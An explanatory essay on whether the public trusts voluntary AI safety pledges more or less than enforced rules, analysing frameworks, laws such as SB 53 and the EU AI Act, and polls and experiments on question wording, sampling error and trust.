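# Public trust in voluntary and enforced AI safety commitments

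## Voluntary pledges, enforced rules and the meaning of trust

An AI safety commitment is a statement by an AI company about what it will do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. A company might commit to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, to let outsiders check the tests, or to hold the model back if the tests go badly. A *voluntary commitment* is one that no public authority can compel the company to keep. An *enforced commitment* is a duty set by law, with a public body that can check whether the company complies and penalise it if it does not. *Self-regulation* means that companies set, apply and police their own rules.

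Few people outside the industry can inspect a model, so most people who form a view about AI safety commitments are deciding whom to rely on. People who argue for regulation often cite polls to show that the public trusts binding rules and distrusts pledges. Whether the polls show this depends on which commitments respondents had in mind and what they took "trust" to mean.

### The range of commitments

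The weakest form of commitment is a bare promise. Nautilus reported in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed in a September 2026 post on X to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work permanently inside the company.

A *safety framework* is a more definite commitment, in which a developer publishes the risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company itself describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The core of a framework is usually what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the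 company will delay the model if they are not. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

An industry code puts many companies under common terms. The nearest AI example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though companies sign it as a way to meet duties they already have under the EU's AI Act. A company can also make its pledge to a government, as six did in the White House accord of September 2026. That accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

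A law gives a public authority the power to act on a breach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it sets no particular standards for the contents, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis *SB 53*. The AI Act goes furthest, because since August 2026 it has let the European Commission demand access to a model for evaluation, fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have the model withdrawn or recalled.

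The same commitment can be voluntary, enforced or something in between. Karnofsky's if-then commitments can work as company policy or as regulation. In California, a company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Voluntary safety commitments*, a game-theory paper, models another mixture, in which developers choose whether to pledge, but those who break a pledge face a sanction from their peers or the government. A survey question that contrasts "voluntary" with "regulation" leaves out mixed cases like these, which make up a fair amount of real policy.

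### What a survey may mean by trust

*Trust* here means willingness to rely on a person or body to do what one expects when one cannot check everything oneself. It is therefore always trust in someone or something to do a particular task. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says she might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Someone asked "Do you trust teachers?" would sensibly reply "To do what?", but respondents can't give that answer on a pollster's form.

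Questions about trust in AI safety commitments can concern at least four things: the company, the promise, the regulator and the technology. Trusting the company means believing that it has good intentions and is competent. Trusting the promise means only expecting the company to do this one thing. A person may think a developer reckless and still expect it to publish its test results on time, because publishing is easy and a failure to publish would be obvious. Trust in the regulator involves both its honesty and its capacity, since an honest agency can have too few engineers to notice a breach. Trust in the technology might mean relying on a chatbot's answer about a medicine, or believing that AI in general will not do great harm.

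Polls often measure one kind of trust, and readers then quote the result as if it settled a question about another. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys taken mostly in 2022 and 2023, so its figures are dated, but the pattern is useful. In May 2023, only 18% of British adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. In the same period, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The first figure measures trust in companies and the second measures trust in a regulator. None of the figures in the review measures whether people expected a company to keep a particular promise, which is what a reader judging a safety commitment would most want to know.

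People's answers to pollsters may also differ from their behaviour. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill observed that people who say they distrust the drug industry mostly go on taking its medicines. She argued that people's actions are better evidence of trust than their words when they have alternatives, but acknowledged that actions are little evidence either way when they have no choice. Behaviour is therefore a poor test of trust in AI safety, because a person can stop using a chatbot but can't opt out of the risk that someone else uses a model to make a weapon. That leaves surveys, despite their faults, as most of the available evidence.

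### Trust and trustworthiness

Even if a survey did find that enforcement raises trust, that might not be good news. *Trustworthiness* is the competence, honesty and reliability that would make trust well placed, whether or not anyone trusts. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that trust has value for the person who gives it only if it goes to someone who deserves it. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff were ruined because they trusted him. Misplaced distrust also does harm, as when parents who wrongly distrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. O'Neill therefore proposed aiming for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. By that standard, a campaign that raised public trust in a careless AI developer would be a failure.

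O'Neill argues that polls cannot show who is trustworthy, because people can hold an attitude without any evidence for it, and she calls the empirical study of trust largely a distraction. She is surely right about the practical question of whom to rely on, since finding out whether an AI company deserves the trust it gets requires looking at what the company did. But asking people is the obvious way to study whether seeing a penalty changes what they believe.

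On her account of accountability, rules with sanctions give institutions a reason to behave well, and they can also give outsiders evidence about which institutions do. A system may achieve one without the other. Her example is the medical consent form, which doctors must use but many patients cannot understand. A possible AI example is in SB 53, which requires developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state keeps those summaries confidential, so the requirement may well discipline developers without giving the public any evidence about which of them to trust.

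She also raises the possibility that enforcement does not produce trust. In the 2009 lecture she said that Britain had spent two or three decades tightening accountability while polls showed falling trust in the people held to account. This is weak evidence, because the two trends may be unrelated, and in her later talk she said that polls over time show little sign of a general decline. Still, it is reason enough to test whether more enforcement leads to more trust rather than assume it.

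### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the argument over public opinion and AI rules runs together three different claims:

- People prefer enforced rules to voluntary pledges.
- People trust a commitment more when it is enforced.
- Enforcement makes people trust AI more.

People can prefer enforced rules to voluntary pledges without trusting a company more when its pledge is enforced. In an invented example, a developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model before release. A pollster asks 1,000 adults whether this should be left to the company or made a legal duty with fines, and 780 choose the legal duty. The pollster then randomly splits a new sample in half. One half reads that the promise is voluntary, and the other reads that a regulator can fine the company for breaking it. In each half, 31% expect the company to keep its word, and 40% would rely on its chatbot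 for advice about a medicine.

People in this example clearly prefer enforcement, but it has not increased their trust in the promise or the product. These views are consistent, since people may expect the company's lawyers to outlast the regulator and still think a company should be punished for breaking a safety promise.

There are signs of something similar in real polls. Dreksler and colleagues cite a September 2023 survey in which 60% of British respondents said their government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the poll four months earlier, 68% doubted the government's ability to regulate it well. If both polls sampled the same public and opinion held steady between them, at least 28% of people (60 plus 68, minus 100) wanted more regulation from a government they did not trust to do it well. The overlap could be much larger.

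People can also come to trust the promise more without trusting AI more. They may fully believe that the law will force the laboratory tests to happen but doubt that the tests can find the dangers that matter. The law itself may also alarm people, since governments do not usually inspect harmless things.

Hilary Sutcliffe, who directed a project on trust in technology governance, makes an optimistic case for enforcement in *If "trust is a must," three practical things that AI regulators need to do* (Carnegie Council, 2022). She argues that visible enforcement earns trust in governance, and "potentially" then trust in AI's applications. She is right to qualify the second step. She cites a 2020 British government review in which trust in the rules governing technology was the best single predictor of whether a person thought digital technology had a role in the response to COVID-19, but this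 doesn't show that one caused the other. Some people are more trusting than others, and they would tend to score high on both questions even if the rules had no effect on anyone.

### The case for enforcement and the case for pledges

The basic argument for enforcement is that a penalty changes what the promiser has reason to do. Let keeping a promise cost a company C, for example in sales lost to a delayed release. If it breaks the promise, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and it then loses R in reputation and pays a fine F. A company that looks only at money keeps its promise when

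C < p × (R + F).

A voluntary pledge carries no fine. In an invented example, keeping a promise means a delay that costs a company $50 million. If the company breaks the promise, it has a one in two chance of being discovered, and discovery would do $40 million of damage to its reputation. The expected cost of breaking the promise is $20 million, less than the cost of the delay, so the company breaks it. Adding a fine of $100 million raises the expected cost to $70 million, and the company waits. But if the chance of discovery drops to one in five, the expected cost falls to $28 million and the fine no longer deters the company. Inspection therefore matters about as much as the size of the penalty.

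The size of a fine still matters. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. In the example above, one such fine would add half a million dollars to the expected cost without changing the outcome. The law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The European limit of 3% would come to at least $15 million for the same companies. Sutcliffe warns that firms often treat even large fines as a cost of doing business.

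A company that spends money on safety can lose ground to rivals that don't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this steadily pushes companies to weaken their voluntary commitments, especially since each company can revise its own. A law that covers all the rivals removes at least part of the disadvantage.

The argument for voluntary pledges starts from how little anyone knows about the risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, notes that nuclear regulators can put numbers on a short list of ways a reactor core might fail. AI has no comparable list, and mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky would have companies treat their commitments the way they treat products: release a rough version early, see what goes wrong, and improve it. A company can publish a revision whenever it learns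 something, whereas every change to a statute means another political fight. Companies also have the models and the engineers, so they can find out which tests are practical before a legislature makes any of them compulsory. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

Critics complain that such commitments are vague. Karnofsky replied in 2024 that the realistic alternative was no risk management at all until the science was settled. That argument is weaker now that California and the EU have binding rules, but the rules also partly support his position. He had suggested laws that require companies to publish their risk practices and let them decide the details, and California enacted roughly that a year later. Company frameworks also served as a foundation for both laws, as GovAI, a research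 centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, considers this progression normal and points to aviation, where company practices became industry standards and then law. On this view, a pledge is an early step towards a binding rule, though it isn't guaranteed to become one.

The two arguments also conflict over room to revise commitments. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, included a commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A defender of pledges can call this learning from experience. Many outsiders who follow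 the company closely called it a broken promise, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Governments go back on their rules too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives the example of Executive Order 14179, which revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. But a company cannot release itself from a legal duty just because the duty has become difficult to meet.

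## How question wording changes what a poll finds

The size of the public majority for binding AI rules depends heavily on how the pollster asks the question. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 62% wanted the federal government to lead on AI safety standards and 24% wanted AI companies to. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI. Proposals from governments beat proposals from technology firms by about 3 percentage points, and the gap was about the same among Americans.

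Someone who saw only the survey would conclude that voters overwhelmingly want the government in charge, while someone who saw only the experiment might conclude that voters hardly care. Both results can be right, but understanding why requires knowing how each type of question affects the answers and how much error to allow for.

The survey's sponsor has an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute calls itself an independent research organisation, but its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs an advocacy and lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network. In an appeal for funds, the institute credits its polling with influencing how policymakers treat AI risk. This is a reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the survey. The institute published the wording of every question and detailed breakdowns of the answers, and most of the criticisms below are based on those documents.

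### What each type of question tends to hide

The institute got its biggest majorities by asking people whether they agreed with a statement. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. This tendency, called acquiescence bias, can inflate estimates of how many people believe false political claims, according to *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that less educated people are more prone to this bias, and recommends offering a choice between two statements instead.

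The link with education allows a rough check. On the institute's eight questions about federal oversight that used other formats, college graduates were 4 to 14 points more favourable than everyone else, according to its *AI Crosstabs* (2026). On the three agree/disagree questions, they were only 2 to 4 points more favourable. The gap could be smaller because some less educated respondents were agreeing out of habit, or because almost everybody wants an off switch, which would leave little room for groups to differ.

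The third agree/disagree statement has a separate fault. It is what pollsters call a double-barrelled question, because it asks for one answer to two claims. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% did. Someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it has no good way to answer.

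Respondents to a support/oppose question say whether they favour a single proposal. The usual weakness of these questions is that they leave out the proposal's drawbacks. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% favoured it when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The AI Policy Institute's support/oppose questions on oversight were better because they gave an argument from each side.

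Even when a question mentions a proposal's costs, people can support the proposal and still prefer something else. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared AI safety standards, and Republicans supported the idea by 49% to 33%. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting independently, and six in ten Republicans chose to act independently. The wording and samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many Republicans who support cooperation would still choose independent action if offered it.

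A *forced-choice question* makes the respondent pick between two stated positions, often with a "not sure" option. This deals with acquiescence, because there is no single statement to agree with, but the result depends on the alternative offered. When the institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban, but 21% of the same voters chose it when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. An advocate could truthfully quote either number. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to regulated ones, although the description of the ban stayed the same.

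Forced-choice questions also leave out any answer the pollster did not list. A voter who liked California's mixed arrangement would have had to label it either company-led or government-led.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat people with no opinion. When the institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 14% of respondents were not sure. Leaving them out turns 62% to 24% into 72% to 28%, which sounds more decisive although no one's answer has changed. If the pollster doesn't offer a "not sure" option, people without a view have to pick a side or skip the question. iMediaEthics' *What Pew’s Defense of Polling Accuracy Tells Us* argues that forced choices make large numbers of Americans seem to hold opinions on subjects they have never thought about, and that these opinions shift with small changes in wording. The criticism has some force here, because few voters can have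 spent much time comparing voluntary and required pre-release review before the institute asked them about it.

### The eight questions about oversight

The institute's report claims that support for federal oversight persists however the question is framed. It gives eight results, all from the same survey:

| What the institute asked | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
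| Mandatory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
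| Support or oppose government national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

A majority on all eight questions is decent evidence that likely voters lean towards oversight, but weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the questions also differ in substance. The standard way to isolate that effect is to give two versions of a question to random halves of the sample, so that only the wording can explain a difference. The institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, but its crosstabs list about 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions, so the same people answered all of them. People who have just endorsed oversight may want to stay consistent.

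Only some of the eight questions concern binding rules. The testing question, which drew the lowest support, described the government as working with companies "to let government experts test" their models, without mentioning any requirement to take part. At least 24% of respondents (59 plus 65, minus 100) must have both supported that arrangement and chosen required review over voluntary review. Evidently, people can want a legal duty and still welcome voluntary cooperation in the meantime.

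The question closest to this subject compared voluntary and required review. Voluntary review would let companies choose whether the government tests their most advanced models before release, while required review would make them submit those models. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but this question gave no arguments. That may be an advantage, since no slanted argument could sway respondents. However, if respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had just read two that gave arguments for and against checking models before release, the first of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Earlier questions can substantially change people's answers. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country if it had just asked them about President Bush, and 78% if it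 had not.

The question about who should lead on standards included an argument for each side, that companies understand the technology best and that the risks could affect the public and national security. But it described company-led standards as ones that companies would develop and follow, "with the companies themselves evaluating whether they are meeting those standards". Under the government-led option, the government would both set the standards and check compliance. The 62% who chose the government therefore probably include voters who would trust companies to write the rules but not to assess their own compliance, as well as voters who object to companies writing the rules.

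Answers to the eight questions can show that voters want a legal duty, and in some cases that they want the government to check compliance. None of the questions mentions a fine or any other penalty, so the answers cannot show what difference a visible punishment makes.

### Margins of error and unreliable respondents

The institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points. If it could repeat the survey many times with random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 4.2 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample the margin is

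margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. For 1,007 people that comes to 0.98 ÷ √1,007, or ±3.1 points.

The reported margin is wider than that, at ±4.2 points. A random sample of about 545 people would give the same margin, since (0.98 ÷ 0.042)² is about 545. The loss of precision presumably comes from weighting. If a sample contains too few young men, for example, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, so the result depends more on fewer people. The actual sample size divided by this effective size is the *design effect*, here about 1.85. Not every pollster publishes it, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for its 1,330 respondents, which reproduces its stated margin of ±3.5 points.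 Verasight (2026) also allows for the design effect in the ±2.8 points it reports for 1,690 adults.

A lead has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, because a voter who switches sides lowers one option's share and raises the other's. With an effective sample of 545, the government's 38-point lead over companies has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so sampling error cannot explain it.

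But the formula assumes random sampling, and the institute bought its sample from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, usually for a reward. Some of them click through without reading. Mercer (2026) tested for this in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* by asking 11,114 opt-in respondents about things that almost certainly had not happened to them. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, which should help, though Mercer notes that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents. The institute also points out that the polling company YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar answers. That is mildly reassuring, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers,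 so the two polls could share some errors.

Opt-in polls are especially unreliable for young people, because bogus respondents often claim to be young. In a 2023 Pew Research Center study, errors in opt-in samples were on average nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for all adults. Such errors may affect the institute's survey result for voters aged 18 to 34, of whom only 50% chose required review, 28% chose voluntary review and 22% were not sure.

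There were 215 people in that group. If weighting reduced precision as much for this group as for the full sample, the effective sample size is about 116 and the margin of error is ±9 points. Bogus answers could also have lowered the figure. If one in five of these respondents picked at random among the three answers and the rest shared the views of voters in general, support for required review would have been about 59% instead of 65%. Random answers alone would have lowered it to 50% only if nearly half the group had given them, so younger voters are probably somewhat less supportive of required review. The same group preferred the government to lead on standards by 49% to 35%, but the margin of error on that 14-point lead is about 16 points. The 185 Black respondents were almost evenly split on the same question, at 41% to 40%. These results are worth following up with larger samples,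 but they are too uncertain to support a headline about what either group thinks.

### The conjoint experiment

In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. Lundgren and Tallberg used three features with two versions each:

- The purpose of the regulation was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
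- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

A respondent might see a proposal from government authorities for national rules to protect safety next to one from technology firms for international rules to promote innovation. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred, with no "not sure" option, and rated both on a seven-point scale. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. That makes 18 proposals per person and 256,302 in all.

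The experiment's main measure is the *marginal mean*, the share of times people chose a proposal with a given version of a feature. People chose one proposal from each pair, so if they ignored a feature, both of its versions would score 50%. Proposals from governments scored about 51.4% and those from technology firms about 48.6%, a gap of 2.9 points. Safety scored about 56.3% and innovation about 43.7%, a gap of 12.5 points.

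These gaps understate the preferences a little. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals came from the same kind of author, so authorship could not affect the choice. In the pairs where the kind of author differed, the government's proposal won about 52.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for safety is about 61%.

The results varied widely between countries. In the table below, a negative number means that people preferred proposals from technology firms, and the intervals come from the paper's standard errors.

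| Country | Government over firms (points) | 95% interval | Safety over innovation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.5 | 9.0 to 11.9 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 4.2 to 7.2 | 21.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.2 | 2.2 to 8.2 | 22.2 |
| United States | 2.8 | 1.3 to 4.3 | 16.8 |
| India | 1.6 | −1.5 to 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Brazil | −2.6 | −4.4 to −0.8 | 9.3 |
| South Africa | −3.0 | −6.5 to 0.6 | 14.2 |
| All seven | 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.8 | 12.5 |

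Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. The intervals for India and South Africa include zero, so neither shows a clear preference. The claim that "people around the world want governments to regulate AI, not companies" therefore overgeneralizes, even though the average across the seven countries favors government regulation.

The preference for government rules also varied by setting. It was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but 0.6 in the workplace, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The government is also a main user of the technology in policing and warfare, so choosing government rules there partly means letting the state regulate itself. None of the three settings closely resembles a company deciding whether to release a dangerous new model.

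The experiment has weaknesses too. Its respondents also came from online panels, and 39% of them failed a demanding attention check, although the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded those people. Respondents chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, which gave it an advantage of nearly 12 points, about four times the advantage of coming from a government. Randomisation stops this order effect from favouring either side, but the effect suggests that many of the choices were not deeply considered.

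The preference for government grew during the survey. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the overall average was 2.9 points, the preference in the first block must have been only about half a point. Perhaps people needed practice before they noticed who was proposing the rules, or perhaps repetition made them look for a new basis for choosing. A shorter experiment might have found almost no preference.

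Unlike the choices, the ratings amount to support/oppose questions. The least popular combination, national rules from technology firms to promote innovation, still scored about 4.5 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. A pollster who asked only about that proposal could have reported that the public leaned in favour of it.

### How 62% to 24% fits with a gap of 3 points

People in the poll considered only who should make the rules, whereas people in the experiment weighed that against two other features. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 72% of people would choose a government's proposal over an otherwise identical one from technology firms, and 28% would choose the firms' proposal. This matches the institute's result with the "not sure" answers excluded. Suppose also that everyone cares more about the other two features and considers who makes the rules only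 to break a tie.

Each pair of proposals could match or differ on three features, and the survey software never showed two identical proposals, which leaves seven equally common combinations. In one of these, the proposals differ only in who makes the rules, and the government version wins by 44 points. In the other six, either both proposals have the same kind of rule-maker or another feature settles the choice, so the preference for government has no effect. The average gap across all pairs is therefore 44 ÷ 7, or about 6 points.

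So a preference of more than two to one can appear in a conjoint experiment as a gap of 6 points. The actual American gap was 2.8 points, so something else must be reducing it. Part of the reduction may come from differences in subject matter and in how company-led rules were described.

Another likely reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents what each proposal was for. People answering the institute's question had to guess how companies would behave, and many may have chosen the government because they expected companies to put profit before safety. In the experiment, respondents might read that a proposal from technology firms was meant to protect people's safety. Anyone who took that at face value lost a main reason to prefer the government.

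According to the paper's estimates, people would choose a national, safety-focused proposal from technology firms about 53% of the time, and a national, innovation-focused one from the government about 44% of the time. The purpose of the rules mattered more than who made them, which offers some encouragement to defenders of voluntary commitments. But outside an experiment, nobody guarantees that a company's safety rules are really about safety. The public has to decide whether to believe that they are, and the experiment did not test whether people would.

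The institute's result shows that likely US voters, offered only these two arrangements, strongly prefer government-led standards to standards that companies set and assess themselves, but not that they consider this more important than other features of AI policy. In the experiment, government authorship makes a proposal slightly more popular on average when its purpose and level are fixed. This doesn't mean the public is almost evenly split over who should regulate AI, because a marginal mean combines how many people hold a preference with how much it affects their choices.

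Neither result measures trust in a safety commitment. Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately about confidence in institutions. They found that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa, but that even respondents with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred that government have authority over AI.

### A checklist for reading a poll

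- Who paid for the poll, and what would they like it to show? Read the full question before the headline. If the sponsor has not published the wording, give the result little weight.
- Where did the respondents come from? The margin of error covers only chance in sampling, so it says nothing about bogus answers in an opt-in panel. To find the effective sample size, divide 0.98 by the margin, written as a decimal, and square the result. Be especially careful with figures for young people.
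- Could people answer "not sure", and how many did? Before comparing two polls, work out both results without those answers.
- What was the alternative? Quote it along with the percentage, and check whether either option mentioned inspections or penalties. If neither did, the poll is about who should make the rules or whether to have them, and enforcement remains untested.

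## How the public has received companies' safety pledges

Polls suggest that Americans like AI companies' safety pledges, want Congress to make them binding, and don't much trust the companies that make them. But pollsters seldom ask about the pledges themselves. The most direct evidence on whether people expect companies to keep a safety pledge is still an online poll from July 2023. Several polls that could be mistaken for reactions to the big pledge of September 2026 took place before it.

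### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test the security of their systems before release, with help from outside experts, and to guard their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They also promised to develop ways of telling users when AI had made content, and to study the risks AI poses to society. The commitments carried no penalty for a company that broke them.

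Three days later, the polling company Ipsos put the commitments to 1,000 American adults. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) gives some results separately for the 15% who had used an AI chatbot in the past month:

| What people said | All adults | Recent AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Support internal and external security testing | 77% | 83% |
| Support telling users when AI made the content | 76% | 80% |
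| Support spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights | 72% | 81% |
| Support research on AI's risks to society | 70% | not given |
| Support having third parties find and report weaknesses | 66% | 83% |
| Support building AI to address society's biggest challenges | 64% | not given |
| Think keeping the commitments makes a good future with AI more likely | 69% | 80% |
| Trust tech companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly | 48% | 67% |
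| Want Congress to turn the commitments into law | 71% | 80% |
| Had heard of the commitments | 32% | 63% |

Support for the individual pledges is the least informative result, because respondents were asked whether companies should promise something sensible with no stated downside, and they had little reason to say no. It is more informative that 77% supported the testing pledge but only 48% trusted the companies to uphold their commitment, while 42% did not. Ipsos gives a margin of error of ±5.3 points for the poll, or about ±10 points for the gap between trust and distrust, so the 6-point lead for trust could easily be chance. Ipsos rightly described Americans as split.

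Only 32% of adults had heard of the commitments, so the other two-thirds were judging something they had just learned about from the questionnaire. Since 48% trusted the companies to uphold the commitments, at least 16% of adults, or a third of those who trusted the companies, had not known the commitments existed. Their answers presumably reflect what they already thought of technology companies.

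Distrust of the companies can explain only part of the 71% support for a law. Since 48% of adults trusted the companies and 71% wanted Congress to bind them, at least 19% must have done both. That is about two in five of those who trusted the companies, and the real share could be much higher. A person can expect these seven companies to behave and still want a law to cover companies that never signed, or in case one of the seven changes its mind.

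AI users trusted the companies more than other people did and also wanted a law more, which seems to be stronger evidence that distrust is not the main source of demand for a law. But the poll included only about 150 AI users, and Ipsos drew the sample partly from opt-in sources of the kind that attract bogus respondents. Someone who clicks "yes" to everything would appear in the data as an AI user who has heard the news, trusts the companies and wants a law. A fairly small number of such people could produce most of the right-hand column.

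### Why another Ipsos poll that week found only 15% trust

On 27 July, the day after those results came out, Ipsos published a second poll that seemed to contradict them. In *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), 83% of respondents did not trust the companies and 15% did. Distrust was about as high among Republicans (86%) as among Democrats (81%).

The publication date is misleading because Ipsos interviewed these 1,023 people from 16 to 18 June, five weeks before the companies made their commitments. The 83% therefore cannot be a verdict on the pledges. The poll results also make it very unlikely that the commitments raised trust from 15% to 48%. Even if the news had won over everyone who heard it, and the 68% who had not heard it had still trusted the companies at the June rate, total trust in July would have been 32 + (0.15 × 68), or about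 42%, which is below 48%.

Reading about the commitments in the questionnaire may have made some people more trusting. But the two polls differed in other ways that could matter as much:

- In June, people judged companies and groups "developing AI systems". In July, they judged "tech companies", a label that may call to mind the makers of their phones and search engines.
- In June there was no promise to consider. In July, respondents said whether they trusted companies to uphold a commitment.
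- The July question asked people to agree or disagree that they trusted the companies, so acquiescence bias may have raised the figure.
- Ipsos recruited the June sample by picking home addresses at random. The July sample came from opt-in sources.

The mention of a promise is the most interesting difference, but it probably doesn't explain much of the 33-point gap. It could mean that people trust promises more than they trust the companies that make them. But the promise in the July question, "developing AI responsibly", is so loose that keeping it is hardly different from being a responsible company. A question about whether companies would let outsiders test their next model would have tested this much better. A split-sample experiment could also have settled the matter.

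The June poll is better evidence of how far Americans trusted AI developers in general, because of its sample. The July poll is a better guide to whether they expected the companies to keep the pledges, which the June poll did not cover. A few weeks later, Clifford Young and Bernard Mendez drew on both polls in Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* and observed that "support is one thing; trust is another". That is a fair reading, provided the low trust figure is not taken as a response to the pledges.

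### June 2026: voluntary review and the industry's own proposals

The next White House initiative with polls taken around the same time came almost three years later, under a different president. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The news alarmed officials in President Trump's administration, which had until then mostly opposed AI regulation. In June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The final order also rules out using the testing arrangement as authority to require a licence or permit.

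The order is weaker than the 2023 commitments in one respect. Companies haven't promised to accept the government's invitation, so a company that declines hasn't broken its word.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey that month, 65% favoured required review and 22% favoured voluntary review, which suggests that the choice of a voluntary scheme was unpopular with likely voters. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on interviews with 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, covers how people see the industry's motives. Some 43% of respondents thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% were unsure or did not have enough information.

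Verasight's "43% to 9%" result doesn't prove that people see through company pledges, for two reasons. First, Verasight asked about regulations the companies had proposed, which would presumably bind them, and one of the listed ways a company might benefit was by shaping regulation in its own favour. Someone who suspects companies of lobbying for rules that suit them might prefer a voluntary pledge to those rules, or might distrust both. Second, a company may keep a safety pledge for selfish reasons, such as fear for its reputation.

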